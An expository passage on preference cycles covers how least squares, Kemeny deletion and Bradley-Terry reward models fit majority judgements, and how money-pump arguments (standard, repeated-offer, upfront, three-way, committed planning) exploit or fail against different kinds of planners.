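Deletion and least squares can disagree about much more than a tie. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin that the option Kemeny's rule ranks first always has a higher Borda count than the one it ranks last, and that Kemeny's rule always ranks the option with the highest Borda count above the one with the lowest. The two rankings can otherwise differ in any way.

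### Fitting one reward score to human judgements

Developers of language models make a similar repair when they fit a reward model to pairwise human judgements. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A's score is higher by 1. The difference equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A, so the model again assumes that a single set of scores accounts for all the margins, here measured as log odds. Fitting usually means finding the scores that make the observed judgements most probable, instead of minimising squared errors.

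In the twelve-rater example, A and C each win 13 of their 24 comparisons and B wins 10. A and C therefore get equal fitted scores, and B gets a lower one, as with least squares.

| Judgement | Raters who made it | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 58% |
| B over C | 58% | 42% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% |

The model predicts the wrong majority preference between B and C, and no majority between C and A. More data of the same kind would not help, because no set of scores can produce a cycle.

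Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, class Bradley-Terry as a random utility model, which assumes a single utility function and treats departures from it as noise. That description fits the twelve raters poorly, because each of them has a consistent ranking. The alternative is to learn a function that takes two options and predicts which one people prefer. Such a function can represent a cycle, but Benavoli and Azzimonti warn that it needs a lot of data to learn that preferences are transitive where they are. When the learned preferences do form a cycle, the planner still needs some other way to choose.

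A more flexible formula than Bradley-Terry would also fail. Liu and colleagues prove that no reward model can match a majority cycle, and their proof assumes only that a matching model gives the higher score to whichever of two responses most raters prefer.

When raters rank responses at random, as Liu and colleagues assume, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. A cycle among bad responses might not matter, but the chance that one response beats all the others shrinks too. With three raters, that chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses halve it. With many raters, it falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of responses. Liu and colleagues show that it still tends to zero if fewer than half of the raters have arbitrary rankings instead of random ones.

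These results do not show how common cycles are in real training data. The model limits how much more attractive one response can be than another, and a question with one right answer and many obviously wrong ones, for example, probably exceeds those limits.

A fitted reward can also contradict the majority when there is no cycle. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, X, Y. Most raters prefer Z to each of the others, and most prefer X to Y, so the majority's preferences are consistent. Yet the fitted reward ranks X first, because X wins seven of its ten comparisons and Z wins only six. A language model trained to maximise that reward would always answer X if training went far enough. Least squares also ranks X first, while deletion ranks Z first. One could reasonably defend choosing X, since nobody ranks it last and two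 raters rank Z last, but that defence supports a different way of pooling opinions and doesn't depend on there being a cycle.

### What a repair overrules, and how easily it changes

Every repair of a cycle has to overrule at least one preference. In the example, both deletion and least squares put C above B, although the agent prefers B. If the agent holds C and someone offers it B for free, a planner that follows the repaired ranking refuses and forgoes a gain. Worse, if the agent holds B, the planner will pay a small amount to swap it for C, which the agent likes less. This isn't exploitation in the strict sense, because the agent couldn't have kept C for free.

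Just one of the twelve raters can also move C from first place to last. Suppose one of the five who rank the options C, A, B changes to A, B, C. The margin of B over C rises from 1 to 2, and that of C over A falls from 2 to 1. Deletion then overrules the preference for C over A, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

Small changes in the margins change least-squares scores only slightly, but they can still change which option wins. A and C start with equal scores, so any increase in A's margin over B puts A ahead, and any increase in C's margin over A puts C ahead. Since margins are usually estimates, checking how close the runner-up was helps before relying on the winner.

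Adding options can also change the result, even when the new options are of no interest themselves. If A-minus is added, with almost the same margins as A, least squares puts C clearly ahead of A, because C gets credit for beating both. Adding a slightly worse copy of B puts A ahead instead. Deletion is a little less sensitive to added options, but two slightly worse copies of B are enough to move C from first place to last. An exploiter who controls the list of options can therefore partly control the ranking.

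Removing options causes a similar problem. The repaired ranking is C, A, B, but if A drops out of the middle, the only preference left is B over C, and B moves above C. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a major advantage of Kemeny's rule that its rankings stay consistent when options drop out, but this example shows that can't be true of every removal. The order is safe when the first or last option drops out, because any better order for the remaining options would also have improved the original ranking.

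### Repairing again at every offer

When only two options are left, there is no cycle to repair, so the repaired ranking is the agent's original preference. A planner that repairs each pair separately therefore gets A over B, B over C and C over A, which is the cycle it started with. As a result, a myopic planner that repairs only its ranking of the two options currently on offer accepts every trade in the standard money pump, as it would without the repair.

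A naive planner that repairs the preferences over everything it can still reach does better in the standard pump. It aims for C, gets it at the first offer, and stops there. But it loses if the agent starts with B and the exploiter offers A, then C, then B-minus, which is B less a small payment. Suppose the payment changes the margins by 0.1, so that the agent prefers B-minus to C by 0.9. Using deletion at each offer, the planner does the following:

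| Offer | Repaired ranking of what is still within reach | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1: A for B | C, A, B, B-minus | accepts, on the way to C |
| 2: C for A | C, A, B-minus | accepts |
| 3: B-minus for C | B-minus, C | accepts and pays |

At the first two offers, A is still available and the preferences form a cycle, which the planner breaks by disregarding the preference for B-minus over C. At the third offer A is gone, so the planner follows that preference again and pays for B when it could have kept B for free. Least squares does only slightly better. It ties A and C at the second offer, so it allows the same loss but doesn't require it.

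The agent can avoid this by repairing its preferences once, over every option that could come up, and keeping the resulting ranking. In this pump, it would then get C and refuse B-minus. If the fixed ranking puts each option above its own slightly worse copy, no finite series of known offers can leave the agent with the worse copy of an option it could have kept. This holds even for a myopic planner, because every trade it accepts moves it up the same ranking.

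To do this, the planner has to know all the options in advance. Suppose it knows only about B and C, and pays to move from C to B. Then it learns about A, repairs the preferences again, and gets the ranking C, A, B, so it will pay to move back to C. The agent has then paid twice to end up where it began, though this isn't a money pump in the strict sense because the agent didn't know what was coming.

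Keeping the ranking also raises a philosophical difficulty. At the third offer in the pump that starts with B, the planner refuses B-minus only because A was available earlier. If the agent still has its original preferences, this refusal violates Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's name for the assumption that only the parts of the tree still within reach should matter. If the repaired ranking has replaced those preferences, refusing is fine, but then the agent has escaped the pump by giving up its cyclic preferences.

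## Planning by backward induction, and the pumps that defeat it

A backward-induction planner settles its last choices first. Rabinowicz states the procedure for an agent that knows the whole decision tree:

- At each choice point with no further choices after it, the planner finds the result the agent prefers and records that the agent will choose it.
- One step earlier, every action now leads to a known result, because the planner has recorded what follows. It records the action whose result the agent prefers.
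- It continues in this way back to the first choice, and then acts.

If chance affects the outcome, each action leads to a prospect, and the planner compares prospects instead of outcomes. Decision theorists call an agent that plans this way "sophisticated".

### Foresight stops the standard pump

In the standard pump, the agent holds A, and the exploiter offers C, then B, then A-minus. Any refusal ends the dealings. The planner works through the offers from last to first:

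| Offer | Final result if the agent accepts | Final result if it refuses | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-minus for B | A-minus | B | accept |
| B for C | A-minus | C | refuse |
| C for A | C | A | accept |

The agent trades once, keeps C and pays nothing. It prefers C to the option it started with, so it gains from its trade with the exploiter.

In a 1986 passage that Rabinowicz quotes, the philosopher Frederic Schick made the general point that someone who sees "which way the wind is blowing" can turn down an offer and stop the pump. The philosopher Edward McClennen concluded in 1990 that money pumps work only against myopic agents. The planner does better than an agent that refuses every trade, because it can safely accept C, knowing that it will stop there. If it preferred A-minus to C, which would be odd but possible, it would foresee accepting the last two offers, and so it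 would refuse the first and keep A.

Rabinowicz shows that this protection covers cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as a refusal ends the dealings. A planner that accepts the first offer knows where it will end up, so it accepts only if it prefers that result to what it has. It also never completes a full round of trades, because it would then finish with an option it had already held when it had paid less, and it would have foreseen this and stopped at that earlier point.

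### An exploiter that repeats its offers

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump. Two years later, he found a version that foresight doesn't stop, and he published it in 2000. The exploiter makes exactly three offers, and each depends on what the agent holds. The exploiter offers C if the agent holds A, B if it holds C, and A-minus if it holds B. If the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it at the next stage. In Rabinowicz's original version, the agent pays a small amount for every trade, but one payment is enough for the pump to work.

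| Stage | Agent holds | Offer | Final result if it accepts | Final result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A-minus | A-minus | B |
| 3 | C | B | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A-minus | B |
| 2 | A | C | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | A-minus | B |

In every row, the agent prefers the result of accepting, so it makes all three trades and ends up with A-minus, though it could have kept A by refusing them all.

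Refusing no longer lets the agent leave with what it holds. It only means the agent makes one trade fewer and finishes one place further back in the cycle, with a result it always likes less. Rabinowicz uses this to prove that the agent accepts every offer, for any number of stages. Suppose the agent will accept all m offers after the current one. Accepting now then leads to m + 1 more trades, and refusing leads to m. The agent prefers the result of m + 1 trades, because it comes next in the cycle, so it accepts. Since it accepts the last offer, it also accepts the one before that, and so on back to the first. The proof assumes that a small payment never reverses a preference, however many payments the agent has already made.

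The exploiter has to choose the right number of stages. With only two, the planner would start with A and end up with B, which it likes less, but it would not have paid anything. With four, it would end up with C minus what it had paid, which it may well prefer to A.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

To decide whether to accept the first offer, the planner has to forecast what the agent would do after refusing it. But if backward induction is the right way to choose, refusing is a mistake, and an agent that has just made one mistake has some reason to expect another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that irrational choices might become a habit, and then an outside observer could not rely on the forecast either.

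*Money-Pump Arguments* shows that this pump depends on assuming that the agent would stay rational, and go on trusting itself, even after acting irrationally. Without that assumption, the agent could expect that if it accepted C, it would refuse the next two offers against its own preferences and finish with C. It could also expect that if it refused C, it would accept the next two offers and finish with B. It prefers B to C, so it refuses the first offer. Given these forecasts, accepting C would be irrational, so the agent predicts irrational choices only after an irrational one. The forecasts are coherent, and an agent that holds them doesn't pay.

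Rabinowicz answers that the pump is short, so an agent that begins with a firm belief in its own rationality could dismiss one or two lapses as isolated mistakes. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), replies that this answer works only for agents with such a firm belief. An agent that had refused twice might find two unrelated lapses too much of a coincidence and conclude that it tends to act irrationally. Dougherty also accuses Rabinowicz of overlooking that the agent can have evidence of past mistakes before its final choice, but the sentence Dougherty quotes is about the standard pump and is true of it.

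The objection matters less for a planner that is a fixed program. Its designers can start it from any point in the tree, including points it would never reach by itself, and see what it does. But some planners carry out their choices unreliably, or learn about themselves from their own past behaviour, and for them the forecast after a refusal may be wrong.

### Paying first

*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's own pump, the Upfront Money Pump, which avoids the problem. The agent holds A, and the exploiter offers A-minus, then B, then C, each in exchange for A. Here the dealings end if the agent accepts an offer, and the exploiter makes the next offer if the agent refuses. Offering A-minus for A amounts to asking for money in return for nothing. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*,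 describes this first offer more naturally as a chance to pay a small sum to keep A with no more trades.

From last to first, the planner reasons as follows:

| Offer | Final result if the agent accepts | Final result if it refuses | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | C | A | accept |
| B for A | B | C | accept |
| A-minus for A | A-minus | B | accept |

So the agent pays at once and keeps A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

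This happens because, if the planner faced only the last two offers, it would swap A for B to avoid ending up with C. It prefers A to B, so it wants to prevent its own later swap, and the only way it can see to do that is to pay the exploiter to go away.

The same design works for longer cycles. If the agent prefers each option in a list to the next, and the last option to the first, the exploiter starts by asking for a payment to keep the first option, then offers the second, the third and so on to the end of the list. The planner would accept the last option, so it would accept the one before it, and so on back to the payment.

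### Why the upfront pump survives the objection

At every choice point in the upfront pump, backward induction recommends the action that ends the dealings. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such decision problems BI-terminating. Rabinowicz had already defended backward induction for games with this property in *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998).

The defence needs only a weak assumption about trust. Wherever the agent can get to without an irrational choice, it acts rationally, and it trusts itself to do so at later points that it can also reach without an irrational choice. Nothing follows about what it would do or expect after a mistake. The proof has two steps, each of which derives a contradiction:

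- Suppose that it is rational to refuse A-minus and then rational to refuse B. The agent can then reach the offer of C without a mistake, so it would accept C, and it knows this when the exploiter offers B. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B is irrational. The two refusals cannot both be rational.
- Now suppose that it is rational to refuse A-minus. Refusing B must then be irrational, so the agent would accept B, and it knows this when the exploiter offers A-minus. But it prefers A-minus to B, so refusing A-minus is irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

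Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational, so the agent would reach the later offers only by making a mistake. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent would behave after a mistake, because it is based only on what would follow if refusing were not one.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that nothing rules out accepting, so the agent still has a rational choice. The agent may well expect to end up with B if it doesn't pay, and in that case paying is plainly the rational choice.

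The same kind of proof does not work for the pump with repeated offers. If refusing the first offer is rational, the agent would provably finish with B. A contradiction would require showing that accepting leads to A-minus. But accepting might be irrational, and in that case the weak assumption does not determine what the agent would do next.

Foresight protects agents with cyclic preferences against the standard pump, but not against every pump. Gustafsson remarks that this point "has not quite caught on yet", and cites works from 2020 and 2022 by the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick as examples.

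### A million dollars, a cent at a time

The payment can be large. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A even when the preferred option costs one cent more, whatever the prices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use these preferences to build what they call the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, and the one before that is A for three. Each earlier offer costs one cent more, back to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02.

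The planner would accept the last offer, since it prefers C less one cent to A. Refusing the offer before that would therefore leave it with C less one cent, so it would accept B less two cents, which it prefers. At the offer before that, it would accept A less three cents, which it prefers to B less two. After just over a hundred million such steps, it reaches the first offer, where it prefers A less $1,000,000.02 to B less $1,000,000.01, and pays. It never compares this with keeping A for free, because it has concluded that it would not keep A if it refused.

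The tree is still BI-terminating, so here too the agent does not have to trust itself after a mistake. The assumption about preferences seems doubtful, though. An agent might well stop caring which option it gets once the bill is large enough. Suppose its preferences stay cyclic for payments up to $500, and above that it prefers whatever costs less. It would then refuse the more expensive offers, because it would expect a cheaper one later, and accept at about $500. An exploiter that knows this limit can start the series of offers there. The agent's losses are limited by the range of payments over which its preferences stay cyclic, not by the planner.

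### When looking ahead makes things worse

The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on a myopic planner. The planner first refuses to trade A for A-minus, then refuses to trade A for B, because it prefers A in both cases. Finally it trades A for C, which it prefers to A, so it ends up with C without paying anything. It never foresees the swap to B, so it has no reason to pay for protection against it.

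The table gives the possible results for three planners in the three pumps. The naive planner here aims for any option in the uncovered set, which it recomputes at each offer.

| Planner | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A-minus | A-minus | C |
| Naive | A, C or A-minus | B, C or A-minus | B or C |
| Backward-induction | C | A-minus | A-minus |

None of the three planners is safe in every decision tree. The myopic planner escapes the upfront pump only because of how the offers are arranged, and it can be exploited if their order is reversed and a refusal ends the dealings. The naive planner never pays in the upfront pump, but it may take B when it could have kept A.

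Foresight helps in the standard pump because the agent's later choices would cost it money, and it can stop before reaching them. In the upfront pump, the later choices would leave the agent with B but cost it no money. The planner loses money trying to avoid that outcome. An exploiter therefore has to know what kind of planner it faces. If it tries the upfront pump on a myopic planner, it merely exchanges C for A.

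The Ruinous Upfront Money Pump shows the same contrast on a larger scale. A myopic planner would refuse C until the price fell to an amount it would pay to have C instead of A. That amount might be fairly large, but the planner would get an option it did not already have.

### Missing a gain by looking ahead

In an earlier decision tree, a backward-induction planner misses a benefit instead of paying. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) presents this as another way foresight can be self-defeating. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter offers to trade it B for A, then C for B, then A-plus for C. A-plus is A with some extra money, but the agent still prefers C to it. If the agent refuses any offer, the trading ends.

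The agent would refuse A-plus in the last trade because it prefers C. Accepting C would therefore leave it with C, so it would refuse that trade too, because it prefers B. Accepting B would then leave it with B, and it prefers A, so it refuses the first trade and keeps A. Accepting all three trades would have given it A and more money. A myopic planner does no better, since it also prefers A to B and refuses the first trade.

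This tree is also BI-terminating, so the result doesn't depend on the agent still trusting itself to choose rationally after a mistake. But the agent only misses out on A-plus, and nobody takes anything from it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that Rabinowicz continued to believe actual exploitation would need a tree that was not BI-terminating. The upfront pump, which they describe as an inversion of this one, is a counterexample. It replaces the benefit at the end with a cost at the beginning, and the dealings end when the agent accepts an offer rather than when it refuses one.

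A forgone gain in a tree this short still counts somewhat against the agent's preferences. An endless series of offers can force any agent to forgo a gain. But in a finite tree without chance events, backward induction always gets an agent with a complete and consistent ranking the best result it could have reached, so this agent misses A-plus only because its preferences are cyclic.

### A pump that does without backward induction

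Dougherty avoids the problem of trust differently. His agent owns several goods at once, and he argues that it should accept each trade whatever it does about the others. His example uses pints of ice cream, but in terms of A, B and C, the agent starts with one unit of each. The exploiter makes three offers, and refusing one does not prevent the next. It offers a unit of C for a unit of A, then a unit of B for a unit of C, then a unit of A for a unit of B and a small payment.

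Holding the agent's responses to the other offers fixed, the offer of C for A has these results:

| Other offers the agent accepts | If it accepts C for A | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| both | A, B, C, less the payment | A, A, B, less the payment |
| only B for C | B, B, C | A, B, B |
| only A for B | A, C, C, less the payment | A, A, C, less the payment |
| neither | B, C, C | A, B, C |

In every row, accepting leaves the agent with a C where refusing would leave it with an A, and everything else is the same. The agent prefers C to A, so it should accept without having to predict anything. The same reasoning applies to the other two offers. The agent accepts all three and ends up with what it started with, minus the payment. It can foresee this loss, but no single refusal would improve its position.

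Dougherty acknowledges two limits to the argument. First, the agent must rank a unit of C above a unit of A however many of each it already owns. The pump would not work on someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints of ice cream but consistent once they have two or more. Second, the goods must be divisible into units. Dougherty sees no way to extend the argument to cases that fail either condition.

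The agent's choices must also be independent, meaning that they do not influence one another. If accepting the first trade would cause the agent to accept the others, and refusing it would cause the agent to refuse them, the agent should compare the bottom right of the table with the top left, and refuse. Dougherty thinks the choices are independent if they do not change the agent's preferences and the agent chooses solely on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that we may assume these two conditions, and also doubt that they would be enough. A choice now could damage the agent's rationality later, and an irrational agent might refuse a trade because it prefers to accept it.

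That reply seems strained for a working planner, because its designers can usually check whether an early choice affects how it makes later ones. A bigger obstacle is that the pump requires goods that come in units, and an agent choosing between jobs or plans of action rarely holds one of each. Where the pump does apply, it works against both myopic and backward-induction planners, whereas the upfront pump does not work against both.

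### What step-by-step planning needs from preferences

Planning backwards works well for ordinary preferences, and a theorem about learning agents helps show what is lost when preferences form a cycle. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study agents whose goals come from preferences over whole courses of events rather than from a reward function. The agents have finitely many actions, observations and steps. A policy is optimal if, after every history that could occur, the agent likes the policy's prospect at least as much as that of any other policy.

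They prove that an optimal policy exists, and that planning one step at a time finds it, if the preferences over attainable prospects meet three conditions:

- They are total, which is another word for complete.
- They are transitive.
- They are consistent in a technical sense. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, it also likes a gamble between X and Z at least as much as the same gamble with Y in place of X.

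Under these conditions, there is also an optimal policy that never randomises. The proof builds this policy backwards from the last step, choosing at each history an action whose prospect the agent likes at least as much as any other action's.

The theorem holds even when no single reward function can represent an agent's preferences. For example, an agent might judge prospects by one average score and use another only to break ties. An optimal policy still exists for this agent.

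Total and transitive preferences are not enough, however. In one of Colaço Carr and colleagues' examples, an agent acts twice. At the start, it prefers to take a certain action as rarely as possible, but after one particular first step and observation, it prefers to take that action as often as possible. Its preferences are total and transitive but violate the condition about gambles, and no policy is best both at the start and after that history.

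A preference cycle violates transitivity, and the upfront pump, which involves no chance, shows where the argument then fails. The policy of accepting whatever the exploiter offers passes every check that the theorem requires of an optimal policy. At each offer, the agent prefers the result of following the policy to the result of refusing once and then following it. Together, these checks establish that the agent prefers A-minus to B, B to C, and C to A. If its preferences were transitive, it would therefore like A-minus at least as much as A, and paying would be no worse than refusing every offer. But its preferences are cyclic, and it prefers A to A-minus.

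No other policy is optimal by this definition either, because whichever of the four results a policy leads to, the agent prefers one of the others.

The theorem's conditions apply only to prospects that the agent could attain in the tree it faces. If the cycle includes an option the agent can't attain, and the remaining preferences meet the conditions, backward induction is as reliable as it is for an agent without cyclic preferences.

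### The dilemma

A planner can lose in the upfront pump without explicitly carrying out backward induction. It loses if it correctly predicts its own later choices and, at each offer, chooses the response that leads to the result it prefers. If the exploiter ever offered C, the planner would accept, since nothing comes after. If the exploiter offered B, the planner would predict that it would later accept C, and so it would accept B. It also predicts that it would accept B, so it pays upfront. This holds whether the planner was programmed to act this way or learned to.

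To avoid paying, a planner has to predict itself wrongly or act against a preference. If its predictions are correct, each result that it could reach without paying requires it to go against exactly one preference:

| Final result | Offer at which it goes against a preference | Preference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A-minus | A-minus over B | just under 3 |
| C | B | B over C | 1 |
| A | C | C over A | 2 |

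The margins are the same as in the running example. A planner that gave up its weakest preference would refuse A-minus and B and then take C. The myopic planner also ends up with C, because it fails to predict what it would do.

*Money-Pump Arguments* considers the objection that paying is no sign of irrationality, because the agent cannot secure A when it makes its first choice. It can refuse the first offer, but it cannot make its future self refuse C. Gustafsson replies that he is criticizing the agent's preferences, not its choice. The choice may well be rational given those preferences, but A is out of the agent's control only because they form a cycle. He assumes that the agent will follow its preferences at each later offer, but a designer can build an agent that doesn't. Such an agent could judge each step by a plan it chose at the start, or commit itself to such a plan. Either way,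 it would deliberately go against one of the preferences in the table.

Rabinowicz, in *Safeguards of a disunified mind* (2014), argues that an agent can be exploited only if it decides the issues it faces separately rather than jointly. Deciding jointly is fairly easy when the issues arise at the same time, but it may be burdensome and inconvenient when they are spread out over time. On his view, money pumps therefore support only the conditional advice that an agent that wants to decide issues one at a time should not have preferences that make it exploitable when it does so.

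## Judging each step by the plan chosen at the start

A planner that correctly predicts its later choices can avoid paying in the upfront pump only by going against one of its preferences along the way. Two kinds of planner do this on purpose. A self-regulating planner avoids moves that may lead to a result it would not have chosen directly from all the results within reach. A committed planner keeps to the plan it chose at the start.

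### Self-regulation

Self-regulation adds a step to backward induction. At each choice, the planner works out which prospects it would choose if it could pick directly from those of all the available plans. Then it predicts where each move may lead. If one move may lead to a prospect it would not have chosen, and another move avoids this, the planner must not make the first move. Gustafsson credits the rule to Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016) and notes that Cubitt and Sugden suggested a similar idea in 2001.

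The rule needs some way of choosing from a larger set, so suppose the planner uses the uncovered set, which here contains A, B and C but not A-minus. Where the rule forbids neither move, suppose the planner goes by its preference between the results. In the upfront pump, the agent holds A and any acceptance ends the dealings. From last to first, the planner reasons as follows:

| Offer | Result if it accepts | Result if it refuses | Move the rule forbids | Planner's choice |
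|---|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | C | A | refusing | accept |
| B for A | B | C | neither | accept |
| A-minus for A | A-minus | B | accepting | refuse |

The planner refuses to pay, then swaps A for B. It loses no money, but the agent prefers A-minus to B, so by the agent's own preferences the planner does worse than the backward-induction planner, which pays and keeps A. This isn't exploitation in the strict sense, because B is not a worse version of A. Still, the agent has given up an option for one it likes less, and the swap would benefit someone who has B and prefers A.

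The pump with repeated offers has the same outcome. Accepting the first offer would lead to A-minus and refusing it would lead to B, so the planner refuses, makes the next two trades and finishes with B. In the standard pump, the planner still stops at C, as it would with backward induction.

Gustafsson's main objection is that self-regulation doesn't affect the proof behind the upfront pump. Adopting a new rule doesn't change the agent's preference for A-minus over B, so refusing to pay is still irrational.

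Gustafsson reports two replies from Ahmed. The first is that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson answers that this is irrelevant to whether rationality forbids cyclic preferences. Ahmed's second reply is that, given what the agent would do later, it should choose a move whose prospect it would also pick from the prospects of all available sequences of choices. Gustafsson objects that this requirement is practically self-regulation again, so the reply assumes what Ahmed needs to show. He adds that the requirement never conflicts with backward induction when preferences satisfy expected utility theory.

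Ahmed's first reply is the more interesting one for someone building a planner, but self-regulation prevents the agent from losing money only in some decision trees.

### Three branches that all end in a payment

The philosopher John Cantwell proposed a pump in 2002 that doesn't rely on backward induction. The agent first picks A, B or C for free. The exploiter then offers to swap that option for the one the agent prefers to it, in return for a small payment. The payment is too small to reverse any of the agent's preferences, so the agent still prefers A-minus (A less the payment) to B, B-minus to C, and C-minus to A.

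| First pick | Exploiter's offer | Final result | How it could have had this for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A-minus | A-minus | pick A and refuse the offer |
| C | B-minus | B-minus | pick B and refuse the offer |
| A | C-minus | C-minus | pick C and refuse the offer |

Whatever the agent picks first, it pays for something it could have had for free. Self-regulation does not prevent this, because it forbids a move only if another move avoids the bad result, and here no move does.

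Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, citing Ahmed, nevertheless reject this Three-Way Money Pump as an exploitation scheme. An agent that starts with A may end up with C-minus, which it prefers to A, so it has gained overall rather than paid for something it already had. The exploiter can't count on a more profitable result, because the agent's preferences among A-minus, B-minus and C-minus form a cycle and so don't determine its first choice.

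The defence is weaker for a planner with a fixed way of breaking cycles. Given the margins in the running example, deleting the weakest preference puts C-minus first, so the planner would pick A and then pay to swap it for C-minus. An exploiter that knew this could wait for an agent that already owned C. The agent would trade C for A and then A for C-minus, though it could have kept C by refusing both trades. This is a genuine money pump, but it works only if the exploiter can predict the planner's tie-breaking.

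### A pump with three equal chances

Gustafsson designed another money pump to exploit self-regulating planners without having to predict how they break ties. It replaces the agent's free first choice with a random draw based on two independent events, E1 with probability 1/3 and E2 with probability 1/2. There are three equally likely cases: E1 occurs, E2 occurs without E1, or neither occurs. The last two each have probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

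| Gamble | E1 occurs (1/3) | Only E2 occurs (1/3) | Neither occurs (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G1-minus | A less one payment | B less one payment | C less one payment |
| G2 | C less two payments | A less two payments | B less two payments |

The agent owns G1. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to swap it for G1-minus, which means the agent would make a payment whatever the outcome. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers to swap what the agent has drawn for the entry below it in the G2 row. If two payments are too small to reverse any preference in the cycle, the agent accepts this second offer whatever it drew. For example, if it drew A, it prefers C minus two payments to A.

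Refusing at the start therefore leads to G2. Gustafsson assumes that the agent prefers one gamble to another if they differ only in that every result in the second is a worse version of the equally likely result in the first. G1-minus and G2 both give a one-in-three chance of each of A, B and C, but G1-minus costs one payment and G2 costs two. The agent prefers G1-minus to G2, and G1 to both.

Under self-regulation, the agent looks for a move that avoids any gamble it would not have chosen directly. The agent would choose neither G1-minus nor G2, since each is in effect G1 less a payment, but each move leads to one of them. So the rule forbids neither move, and the agent swaps G1 for G1-minus. It pays however the draw turns out, although it could have kept G1 without paying by refusing every offer. As in the upfront pump, the dealings end once the agent accepts, so the argument doesn't depend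 on the agent trusting itself after a mistake.

The pump depends on how the agent compares gambles. An agent that compared them event by event would prefer G2 to G1, because G2 gives it something it likes better in each of the three cases. It would turn down the first offer, accept the second, and regard the result as an improvement. Gustafsson points out that this agent and the one in his pump follow different principles of dominance, both plausible, and that an agent with these cyclic preferences can't obey both. He counts that as a further argument against the preferences.

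It also matters that the planner makes a new decision after the draw, when it has only two options to compare. If it judged the second offer by the choice it made among whole plans at the start, it could refuse the offer and keep G1. A rule that always referred back to that first choice would be hard to distinguish from commitment.

### Choosing, storing and executing

McClennen set out the committed planner in 1990 under the name of resolute choice. As Rabinowicz describes it, the agent considers every outcome that some path through the tree could reach, picks a path to an outcome worth choosing, and then makes each move on that path. As a procedure, this has three stages:

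- Choose a plan by comparing the prospects of all available plans.
- Store the move it prescribes at every choice point the plan could reach, including those that follow chance events.
- At each choice point, look up the stored move and make it.

In the upfront pump, one such plan is to refuse all three offers. When the exploiter finally offers C, the agent prefers C to A, but it follows the stored plan and refuses. It keeps A and pays nothing.

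The uncovered set permits plans that lead to A, B or C, but not A-minus. The same reasoning protects the planner in any tree it knows in advance. Suppose refusing everything would leave the agent with X, and some other plan would leave it with a worse version of X. If the agent prefers X to the worse version and to everything the worse version beats, then X covers the worse version, and the planner never picks the plan that leads to it. Because the planner chooses only once, at the start, removing options later can't make it switch to that plan.

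The table compares the two planners, both using the uncovered set.

| Pump | Self-regulating planner | Committed planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | C | A, B or C |
| Repeated offers | B | A, B or C |
| Upfront | B | A, B or C |
| Three-Way | A-minus, B-minus or C-minus | A, B or C |

Commitment helps only if there is a plan worth choosing. Rabinowicz notes that a resolute agent has nothing to commit to in a vicious cycle, where no outcome is worth choosing. McClennen avoids the problem by assuming that every set of options contains at least one worth choosing. The uncovered set meets that assumption here, but the Maximization Rule does not.

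### Six readings of commitment

The procedure does not specify what happens to the agent's preferences when it adopts a plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six accounts of this in the literature. They differ in what they imply about an agent that has planned to keep A and is now offered C in exchange for A, the last offer in the upfront pump.

| Reading | What happens at the offer of C |
|---|---|
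| Counter-preferential | The agent prefers C but follows the plan anyway |
| Revision | Adopting the plan has made it prefer A |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan has left it unable to accept |
| Second-order | It prefers C, but a higher-level preference for steadfastness moves it to refuse |
| Fine-grained | It prefers "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having broken it" |
| Conservative | It accepts C, because it keeps to a plan only when it doesn't prefer to deviate |

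McClennen's own account is closest to revision. Rabinowicz illustrates it with a plan to make the first two trades of the standard pump and refuse the third. At the start, the agent prefers the result of the third trade to what it would hold after two. After making two trades as planned, it sees only its current holding as worth choosing. The third trade doesn't tempt it because its commitment to the plan has changed its judgement.

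Gustafsson thinks an escape that requires giving up the cyclic preferences only counts against them. He also argues that allowing revision changes the problem, because the agent can then refuse the first offer with or without revising its preferences, and the decision tree showed only one way of refusing. If we add the missing option, we can also attach a penalty to revising. If the penalty is large enough, the agent will not revise, so it faces the original pump again.

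He also raises his two points about the missing option and its cost against the constraint reading. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and tying himself up was an extra option. The constraint reading is also odd about ability, because someone who has decided to refuse an offer can normally still accept it, even if they certainly won't.

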